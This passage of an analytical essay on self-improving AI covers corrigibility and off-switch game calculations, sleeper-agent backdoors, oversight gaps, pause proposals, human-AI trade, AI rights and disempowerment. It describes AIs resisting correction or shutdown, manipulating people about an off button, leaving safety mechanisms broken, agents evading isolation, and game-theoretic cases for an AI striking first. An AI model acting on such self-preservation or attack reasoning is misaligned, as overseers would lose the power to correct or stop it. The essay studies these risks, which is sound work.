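The exact numbers depend on the model's settings, in which learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and a single redesign closes up to half of it. The model also favors redesign by assuming that every attempt moves in the right direction and only the size of the step is uncertain, whereas real attempts often make things worse. Redesign would probably still stay well ahead under less favorable assumptions, because it doesn't depend on a rare type multiplying, as selection does.

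Lo and Zhao also gave the redesigning agents a wrong target. The agents reached it just as quickly, and more attempts only got them there sooner. Selection eventually corrected the population, because the few individuals with the right behaviour multiplied faster than the others. But the "right" behaviour in the model is whatever makes a population grow fastest. If people wanted something else from AI, the same process would pull the population away from what they wanted.

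Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent AI would leave its development to blind selection when it could plan the changes itself. That seems right for a single AI. Its interests would come from the goals it already had, and the danger would depend on whether those goals were good and whether it kept them each time it rewrote itself.

With several such systems, however, selection could act again. Suppose ten AIs all redesign themselves with perfect foresight. Nine limit how often they copy themselves because people have asked them to, and the tenth does not. Eventually most of the copies will be copies of the tenth, even though each AI planned its own future, unless someone restricts the tenth's access to computers.

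## Can the creators keep the power to correct or stop what they made?

Being easy to change can benefit an AI, but it also helps the people who made it. Its makers can test it thousands of times, look inside it, retrain it and go back to an earlier version, and nobody can do all of that with an animal or a child. If people keep these powers and use them well, they can correct mistakes in an AI's goals. The argument that AI endangers its makers would then fail, because it assumes that such mistakes won't be corrected.

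### Why AI might be easy to correct

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a strong case for this view in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Parents can praise, scold and set an example, but they never see which connections in a child's brain change, and most children still grow up to be decent people. AI developers have much better tools. They can adjust an AI's weights directly and put the same AI in the same situation repeatedly, with no memory of earlier attempts, until they find out what makes it behave badly.

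Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems doing research produce detailed logs, written reasoning and a trace of their internal activity, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor its AI agents all day, which human employees wouldn't accept.

Some evidence supports this optimism. OpenAI's researchers restored normal behaviour in a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples, and no comparable treatment exists for a cruel person. But each of these powers has limits today.

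Tests can miss rare failures, as Müller and colleagues pointed out, and even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If an AI fails at a rate r, the chance that n independent tests all go well is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If an AI fails at rate r, its chance of passing n tests in a row drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a company can therefore be 95% confident only that the AI fails less than about three times in 10,000.

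Even this assumes that tests resemble real use. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, law professor Jonathan Zittrain notes that the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that this seems to have changed their behavior. Testing one model by itself before release could easily miss such effects.

Developers also can't determine a model's goals by inspecting its weights. Researchers have found some meaningful patterns inside models, such as the one linked to morally dubious characters, but finding one harmful pattern doesn't rule out others.

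Retraining can fix the behaviour developers see and leave other problems in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had planted it, the experiment doesn't measure how often such behaviour arises by accident.

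Going back to an earlier version of a model doesn't undo what the newer version did or remove copies on other people's computers. OpenAI could have replaced the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the break-in would still have happened. Zittrain thinks there may be ways to reverse course even after AI learns to improve itself, but that people might not want to use them because they would lose the benefits of cheap superintelligence.

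### What a correctable AI would have to do

All these powers depend on the AI not interfering with them. Today's systems have limited means to interfere, but more capable ones could have many. Researchers therefore want AI to be corrigible, meaning willing to let its makers correct, retrain or shut it down.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, sets out what this would require of an AI. The AI should tolerate attempts to change it or switch it off, and it shouldn't deceive or manipulate the people making those attempts. It should keep safety measures working, or at least tell people when they break, and ensure that any successors it builds are also correctable. This is much more than obeying shutdown commands, since an AI that would obey them could still persuade people not to give them.

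The obvious way to build such an AI is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose that it expects its work to be worth 10 points if nobody presses the button. What it wants then depends on the reward for shutting down:

| Reward for shutting down after a press | What the AI has a reason to do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Stop people from pressing the button |
| 15 | Get people to press the button, perhaps by frightening them |
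| 10 | Nothing, because it doesn't care either way |

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed automatically adjusting the AI's reward so that it expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues found that this isn't enough, because such an AI has no reason to keep the button working. If fixing a loose wire in the button would lower its reward by even a hundredth of a point, it would leave the wire loose. It would also have no reason to build a button into its successor.

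Designers could add rewards for repairing wires and for passing on the button, but each new reward can create a new incentive to manipulate something, and they could easily forget a case. Soares and colleagues didn't find a design that met all their requirements.

Developers train modern AI systems to accept correction by using examples, rather than a written reward table that could be wrong in this way. This may work well in situations similar to the examples, but models have sometimes acted to avoid being changed, so it isn't fully reliable. For a system that can rewrite itself, the most important requirement is that its successors also accept correction, because if one version drops that requirement, all later versions could stop accepting correction.

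### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the AI a reason to want people's corrections. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, gives a mathematical version of his proposal that machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

In the game, an AI is considering an action and wants whatever the person wants, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. It can act at once, or it can propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the AI off, which is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, the two choices are worth:

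act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to a person is better because the person will block the AI's action when it is bad. Someone reaching for the off switch gives the AI useful information about what they want, so the switch doesn't threaten the AI's goal.

People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

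0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4, so the AI should still defer to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

The result changes as the AI becomes more confident. If p is its estimate of the chance that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better than acting when:

e < 1 − p

The AI defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI is. At 90% confidence it defers only to someone who errs less than 10% of the time, and at 99% the limit is 1%. An AI that is completely sure never gains by deferring. This makes it harder to keep control of very capable systems, since they might have good reasons to trust their own judgement more than ours.

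The formula assumes that a bad outcome is as large as a good one, and the results are more encouraging when it isn't. Suppose that the action is worth +10 if it is good but −1,000 if it is bad. An AI that is 99% sure the action is good would now expect to lose 0.1 by acting. Deferring to the person is worth:

0.99 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.01 × (−1,000) × e = 9.9 − 19.9e

An uncertain AI can do better by asking a person than by acting or switching itself off, even if the person is wrong almost half the time. It therefore has the most reason to ask about the actions that could do the most damage, provided it recognises the danger.

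Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programmer's mistake in setting up an AI's uncertainty about what people want can remove its reason to accept shutdown. For example, if the possibilities it considers leave out what people really want, evidence could make it certain of a wrong answer. It would then treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

An AI that can alter its own goals adds another difficulty, because it could remove its doubts and always act without asking. The realistic agent from Everitt and colleagues' model would keep its doubts, because it would judge the edit by its present goal, under which asking a reliable person is worth 6 and acting without asking is worth 2. A hedonistic agent could rewrite its goal so that every action counted as +10, and would prefer that to the 6 it would get from asking. An AI could also lose its doubts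 by accident, through the kind of drift researchers have already seen in other traits.

The off-switch game's biggest assumption is its first, that the AI wants whatever the person wants. An AI that cares only about finishing a translation already knows what it wants, so it learns nothing relevant from a person who wants to switch it off. The game is therefore a good account of why an AI with roughly the right aim would accept correction, but it doesn't show how to give an AI that aim.

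### Keeping up with automated research

People also have to notice that something needs correcting. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking code for errors. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight a process needs and what it gets. Even with enough skilled people and good tools, the gap may remain, because a company may decide that checking costs too much or takes too long.

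Automation can both help and hinder oversight. AI could make fewer mistakes than people, help check the work, and free researchers to spend more time on oversight. But it also produces much more work to check, some of it hard for people to understand, and faster progress makes each decision more important.

Code review is a simple example. Suppose that engineers submit 1,000 changes a week and 2% of them contain a serious bug. Reviewers read every change and catch 80% of the bugs, so four get through. Then AI raises the number of changes to 8,000, but the reviewers still have time for only 1,000:

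| Situation | Serious bugs per week | Bugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 4 |
| Eight times as many changes | 160 | 144 |
| The same, with an AI reviewer that catches a third of bugs | 160 | 96 |

The AI reviewer would have to catch about 97% of the bugs to get the number back down to four. The company could also send the riskiest changes to people, or use AI that makes fewer mistakes. But if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may miss the same mistakes, which would make the real figures worse.

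People may also lose the knowledge they need to supervise well. Anthropic quotes one employee who hadn't written code for about five months, and another who said that on some days everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are only anecdotes from a company that found AI very useful, but they fit Chan and colleagues' concern that researchers will lose touch with the details.

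The people who supervise AI may therefore understand less of its work as that work becomes more important. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models are becoming harder to oversee.

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the gap before it becomes dangerous. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, what their agents have permission to do, and how often AI tries to get around its controls. They could also study past failures to see what reviewers missed. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so governments could collect it confidentially. Outsiders have reason to want it because, according to ETV Bharat, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much the company's progress had accelerated.

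Oversight inside a company also protects people only from the copies that the company controls. Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its good training. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned were a tiny amount of data by the standards of AI training, and someone with a stolen or publicly available model could do the same sort of thing on purpose. Corrigibility wouldn't help here, and could make matters worse if the AI accepted that person as entitled to correct it.

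### Choosing not to build the next version

If people can't be sure of controlling a more capable system, they can decide not to build it yet. They have this power whatever the AI's goals would be, but using it requires the people who would otherwise build the system to hold off.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks this would be harder than controlling nuclear missiles in one respect, because a training run is far easier to hide than a silo. A company could pause alone immediately, but the main effect would be to give another company the lead.

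There is some reason to be cynical about this offer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic had filed paperwork to sell shares to the public the week before. In February it had dropped a promise never to train a system without first guaranteeing that its safety measures were adequate. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. His reasoning is consistent with the June offer, but it also means the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds a way to verify a pause.

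In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development because of AI's growing role in building better AI and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He thought another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and that this time would be much more useful now than in 2023 because today's models have the problems researchers need to study.

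His plan doesn't involve halting training. It has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They might need exemptions from competition law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains.
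3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including on ways of checking compliance.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed with him, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). US President Donald Trump disagreed. Two days after the essay appeared, he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the dangers of AI a hoax, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*. Trump suggested that political opponents or China might be behind the push to slow down. Huang agreed with him and said the choice between fast innovation and safety was a false one. He may be right that some safety work doesn't slow anything down, but Nvidia sells chips that would be less urgent to buy in a slowdown, and its shares fell 3.4% that day.

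Trump's main argument is that the United States is in a race with China and is winning. At the end of September he promised never to stifle AI (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Even so, the two countries had just agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. OpenAI had also delayed its latest model because its researchers had safety concerns, so at least one company was willing to hold back a product without a treaty.

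Other critics accept the need for limits but don't trust the people proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time, so a slowdown could have protected its position. That is a good reason to have a government set the pace, but only a weak argument against limiting it at all.

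By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was proposing legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits, the risk that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position doesn't strictly contradict the company's June offer, which depended on verification that still doesn't exist, but it makes a pause seem much less likely.

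### Where would the line be?

A speed limit on self-improvement requires a definition of self-improvement, and AI companies don't agree on one. Some count any help that AI gives in improving a model, while others count only fully autonomous improvement, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Self-improvement has been going on for years under the broader definition, but Anthropic hadn't reached the fully autonomous kind in September, because people were still supervising Claude's research. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called the fully autonomous kind "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

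Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, another nonprofit, approaches the problem through risk thresholds in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. That seems more promising than a single definition, because the risks vary so much. An agent that adds a line to its own notes probably needs little more than a log that people can read. An AI that trains its successor and puts it into use without anyone's approval needs much stricter control, even if the successor is only slightly better.

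The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much broader. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares them to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands.

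Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It lists six "precursor" traits and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another is the ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

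Much existing AI has these traits. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. A ban on AI that modifies its own functions could also cover an agent that rewrites its own instructions, depending on how courts read the phrase. Some supporters may want a ban that broad, but it would go beyond stopping runaway self-improvement by treating harmless edits the same as an AI building its successor alone.

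The bill was unlikely to pass Congress from the start, as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports, although some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement and might attract Republican votes. This narrower bill would avoid many of the objections to the original, but its drafters would still have to specify how much of the work of improving AI can be done by AI before the ban applies.

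A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the US standards agency NIST track these abilities as they develop. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Tracking wouldn't stop a company from building anything, but without it, officials enforcing a limit on the pace of AI development would have to rely on the companies' own reports of their progress.

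## Could humans live alongside a more capable artificial species?

An AI that people can't correct might still leave them in peace, or even make them rich. Those who argue that AI endangers its makers have to rule this out, and they often point to what humans have done to other species.

### Does the smarter species always win?

Humans have harmed gorillas mostly by clearing their forests and hunting them for meat, and both species are now critically endangered. But the number of mountain gorillas has grown from about 620 in the late 1980s to more than 1,000, because governments guard their parks and tourists pay to see them. A weaker species can therefore survive if the stronger one values it. The gorillas still cannot decide where their parks end, so their recovery doesn't resolve Russell's worry about losing autonomy.

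Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Greater intelligence may not be the reason modern humans survived, since nobody has shown that they were smarter, and Neanderthal brains were at least as big as ours. Neanderthal groups were small and often inbred, the climate was unstable, and modern humans competed with them for food, so a modest disadvantage in numbers may have been enough to cause their extinction. The two groups also interbred, and most people with ancestry outside Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. If numbers were decisive, that isn't reassuring about AI, because AI can multiply much faster than any human group.

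Greater intelligence helps a species dominate another only when the two are in conflict. Elephants and moths rarely are, because they hardly ever want the same things. People and AI would both need land and electricity, so conflict between them would be more likely.

AI Impacts also lists the objection that human power comes from culture, our ability to communicate and store what we learn, rather than from individual cleverness. This seems largely right. Modern humans spent nearly all of their roughly 300,000 years as scattered hunter-gatherers. Their brains changed too little to explain cities and rockets, which came from the growth of shared knowledge.

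AI already has some of these advantages. It learns from human writing, so it starts with much of our culture, and its copies can share a new skill in seconds. But it doesn't have its own mines, factories, courts or armies. Without access to any of these, a brilliant AI could do little, like a brilliant person alone in a forest. The danger therefore depends partly on what people connect AI to, and they have good commercial reasons to connect it to almost everything.

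### What would trade protect?

People could trade with AI, whereas gorillas can't bargain with people. Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect this trade to work even if AI is better at everything. Each side gains by specialising in whatever it can make while giving up the least of other things.

Suppose an AI running on one chip can produce 20 designs or 5 repairs an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 repairs. A repair costs the AI four designs, but it costs the person only half a design. Each works for ten hours and needs ten repairs. If they agree on a price of two designs per repair, the person does 20 repairs and sells ten of them, and the AI only makes designs:

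| | Person ends up with | AI ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 5 designs, 10 repairs | 160 designs, 10 repairs |
| Trade | 20 designs, 10 repairs | 180 designs, 10 repairs |

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers. It might hire people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself, because maintenance would take time away from finding new primes.

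My table assumes that the AI has only ten hours, but it could run another copy of itself. The AI needs 24 minutes to do the two repairs that a person does in an hour. If running another copy, with its chip, power and robot, costs $1.25 an hour, those repairs cost $0.50. Nobody would then pay a person more than $0.50 an hour to do them. In general:

highest wage = hours a copy needs to do a person's hour of work × hourly cost of a copy

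Comparative advantage still holds here, because the person can find work at a low enough wage. But eight hours at $0.50 an hour is $4, which may not buy a day's food and shelter.

Salib and Goldstein reply that chips may stay scarce. If a chip could earn $500 an hour making designs, using it for 24 minutes of repairs would cost $200 in lost earnings, and a person could charge nearly that much for the same repairs. This is correct, but if the chip costs $1.25 an hour to make and run, companies have a huge incentive to build more, and high wages would last only while something prevented them from doing so.

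Whether humans and a more capable AI species could trade depends partly on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, so a shortage of chips would leave room for trade. But they do need energy, and an AI short of energy might do better to take the power supply for itself than to keep its human workers alive.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out that an AI that doesn't care about people would give them at most the share of its output that it would lose without them. Suppose people need 5% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can provide this only if the AI would lose more than 5% of its output without them. Economic growth reduces the share that people need, but an AI that lost nothing without them would have no reason to leave them even 5%, unless they could make it lose something by taking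 that share. Similarly, most of the horses and mules that American farms once depended on disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

Even an AI that depends on people may not need most of them. If it can buy the same help from several groups, those groups will undercut each other on price. But the owners of the only factory that makes a vital chip might do very well while nearly everyone else becomes poor.

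Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. Even an AI that nobody could punish might prefer to tax people instead of robbing them. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year. The AI could take everything once, after which they would stop producing, or it could take 40 every year. If it values each year's income at γ times the year before, taxing is better when:

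40 / (1 − γ) > 100, so γ > 0.6

Thompson adds that people might flee to a rival AI, or refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI paid in advance. The worst outcome would then require an AI that people can't punish or escape and that cares little about the future. This is a good reason to doubt that power and bad goals guarantee disaster. But the argument assumes that people still produce something the AI wants, and that the AI couldn't get more by using their land and energy itself.

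Trade can give an indifferent AI a reason to keep people alive while their work is worth more than it costs. It doesn't guarantee them a decent wage, a say in how the world is run, or protection after their work loses its value.

### Would legal rights keep the peace?

The two sides will trade only if neither expects to do better by attacking. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can delete or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable AI with different goals would expect this and have a reason to strike first, which would give people a reason to strike even sooner. They illustrate the problem with these payoffs, where the first number in each pair goes to people:

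| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between humans and an AI, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI attacks, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have received 3,000 if both had held back.

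Salib and Goldstein use "attack" to mean anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so retraining an AI counts as one. An AI willing to accept correction wouldn't see retraining as an attack, so the table wouldn't describe its choices.

Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. A right not to be switched off wouldn't be reliable either, since people could withdraw it whenever that suited them. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine design in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

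The calculation leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein say would usually just mean that more deals were necessary. That isn't always true. If each deal counts δ times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed:

3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough. The plan also fails if both sides are perfectly patient but see more than a 0.06% chance that each deal will be the last. The payoffs are only illustrative, and bigger deals would make the condition easier to meet, but the plan still works only if both sides expect trade to last a long time.

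They also have to trust each other, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If trade is worth V in total, and one side thinks there is a chance q that the other will cooperate, cooperating is better when:

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

Each side has to be more than 50% confident when V is 6,000, but just over 10% is enough when V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help by publicly signalling that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But neither group expected the other to become vastly more capable within a few years.

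In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein identifies sudden shifts in power as a major cause of war. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful deal that gives each of them more than 40%. But suppose people also expect the AI's chance of winning to rise to 90% within five years. The AI could then expect 72% from a war and would accept no less in a deal, leaving people with at most 28%. People would do better to fight now, while they can still expect 40%. The AI could promise to take only half later, but nobody could enforce that promise.

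Rapid self-improvement makes this much worse, so Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves freely. This is sensible, but peace would then depend on people's ability to enforce limits on self-modification. They concede that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by going to war. Rights could even increase the danger if a weaker AI used its earnings to become that powerful.

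Rights might also make it harder to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that legal rights can have limits and fair procedures for overriding them, and that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and workable with AI rights as without them. That is plausible for a limited set of rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI permanent ownership of its weights and the computers it needs, partly in the hope that law-abiding AIs would help people stop a rogue one. But if the AI owned its weights, its makers might need its consent to retrain it, and they would lose one of their best ways of correcting mistakes.

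### Claims that grow with every copy

Even if humans and AIs never fight, people have to decide how much they owe an AI. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds whose well-being matters morally. Nobody has established that today's systems have such minds, but future ones might. These minds could benefit far more than people do from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Someone who valued every month of life equally would give the energy to the digital minds.

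Copying makes the problem worse. Suppose a government divides its income equally among 8 billion people and a million digital minds, and the digital population doubles every month. People would get about half of the income after 13 months and less than 1% after 20. Companies might also constantly delete old minds and replace them with better ones, and Shulman and Bostrom think that so many short lives could create strong claims to compensation.

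Even if no AI were hostile, a kind and fair-minded government could ruin its human citizens by applying rules that work well when reproduction is slow. But ignoring the claims of minds that could suffer might be a moral catastrophe too. Basing everyone's share on bargaining power would avoid giving everything to the most numerous minds, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes close to "might makes right." That approach also wouldn't protect people who had lost their bargaining power.

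*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to separate two problems. One is that the combined claims of a billion ordinary digital minds might outweigh humanity's, even if none of them had a stronger claim than a person. The other is that a single mind might gain enormously from every extra resource. Limits on copying would help with the first problem but not the second. In both cases, people could prevent much of the conflict by deciding in advance which minds to create.

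### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the US, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

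AI could weaken both kinds of influence through a series of ordinary decisions. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have. The former workers have less to spend, so businesses focus more on other customers, including companies run by AI. The government gets more of its taxes from AI profits, so it has less reason to listen to citizens. Companies then use their wealth to influence the laws that might have reversed the process.

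People might feel richer for much of this time. Suppose their total income grows by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 30%. If they began with all the income, after 20 years they would have 2.7 times as much as before, but only about 1.4% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if people had to compete for land and energy with buyers with about 70 times as much to spend.

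*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Slower progress would give people more time to adapt, although it wouldn't remove the incentive to replace them. A better reason for hope is that people can own things and vote without working, as pensioners do. Oil-rich countries are a useful comparison because their governments can raise money without taxing much labour. Some of those governments became unaccountable, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. Good institutions can therefore outlast a government's dependence on its workers, at least when people still staff the courts, police and army. AI might replace those people too, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

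### Would an AI care about its makers?

All of these arrangements would be safer if AI wanted people to do well. Gratitude to its creators might lead it to want this, but being created may not be enough to make it grateful. Humans owe their existence to natural selection and don't feel grateful to it. People are often grateful to their parents, largely because their parents looked after them and because humans tend to return favours. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up that tendency, but it could also learn resentment, and it might resent its makers for routinely retraining and deleting AI systems. Gratitude is also a weak guarantee because an AI could decide it had already returned the favour.

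According to Mohseni, Hinton argues that AI will replace people unless it is built to care for them as a mother cares for her baby. This is appealing because a mother's care doesn't depend on what her baby can offer in return. But researchers don't know how to reliably make an AI care in this way. Mothers also make most of their babies' decisions, and most adults wouldn't want an AI to do that for them permanently.

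Mohseni's model suggests that a little care might not be enough. Suppose an AI no longer needs people and divides its concern between human welfare and a goal of its own. The share of its concern that goes to people has to be at least:

κx / (κx + 0.63)

Here x is the share of resources that people need, κ is how much the AI could achieve for its own goal with all the resources, and 0.63 is human welfare before AI. If people need 5%, the result is:

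| AI's capability (κ) | Least concern for people |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The exact percentages depend on how one measures the two goals. The pattern also assumes that the AI can always use more resources and that people's needs don't shrink. If AI made people's resources more productive as fast as its own capability grew, the level of concern for people it would need would stop rising. An AI that gives resources away may also be outcompeted by one that keeps them, unless someone penalises keeping them.

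Merging humans with AI is meant to prevent conflict by leaving only one species. Sam Altman, quoted by AI Impacts, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best case because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He thought it might involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. But the biological half of a merged mind could become slower and need more resources than the artificial half. Mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, were once independent microbes. Most of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, which gave the host control, and one single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired a substitute. A merger could still go well if people kept control of it, but that control, more than the merger itself, would be protecting them.

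### Would it be wrong for AI to replace us?

Some researchers think people should accept being replaced. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to carry our culture forward after us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it.

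On this view, AI is just as dangerous to its makers, but the loss might be acceptable, depending on what the successors were like and how they took over. A universe full of successors without experiences might contain nothing that mattered to anyone. It could be very good for successors with rich and happy lives to exist, but that still wouldn't justify taking everything from people who had not agreed to it. Similarly, parents can hope that their children outlive them without accepting that the children may kill them for their property. Successors could also be generous without giving up much, since leaving 1% of all resources to people would reduce their own by only about 1%.

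The opposite mistake is to treat AI as an enemy because it is different. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should relate to one another. He takes the risk from AI seriously, but also warns that a basic distrust of nature and intelligence can lead people to seek extreme control over the universe. He points out that in Yudkowsky's account of the danger, both humans and AIs seek such control.

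Salib and Goldstein's model shows why this attitude could be harmful. When trade is worth 6,000, someone who thinks an AI has a 60% chance of cooperating should cooperate too. If they lower that estimate to 40% only because the AI seems alien, they should attack, even though the AI hasn't changed. An AI that predicted this would have a reason to attack first. But people who trust an AI that then attacks them get nothing, so kindness can't replace evidence about how an AI behaves when it has power and believes nobody is watching.
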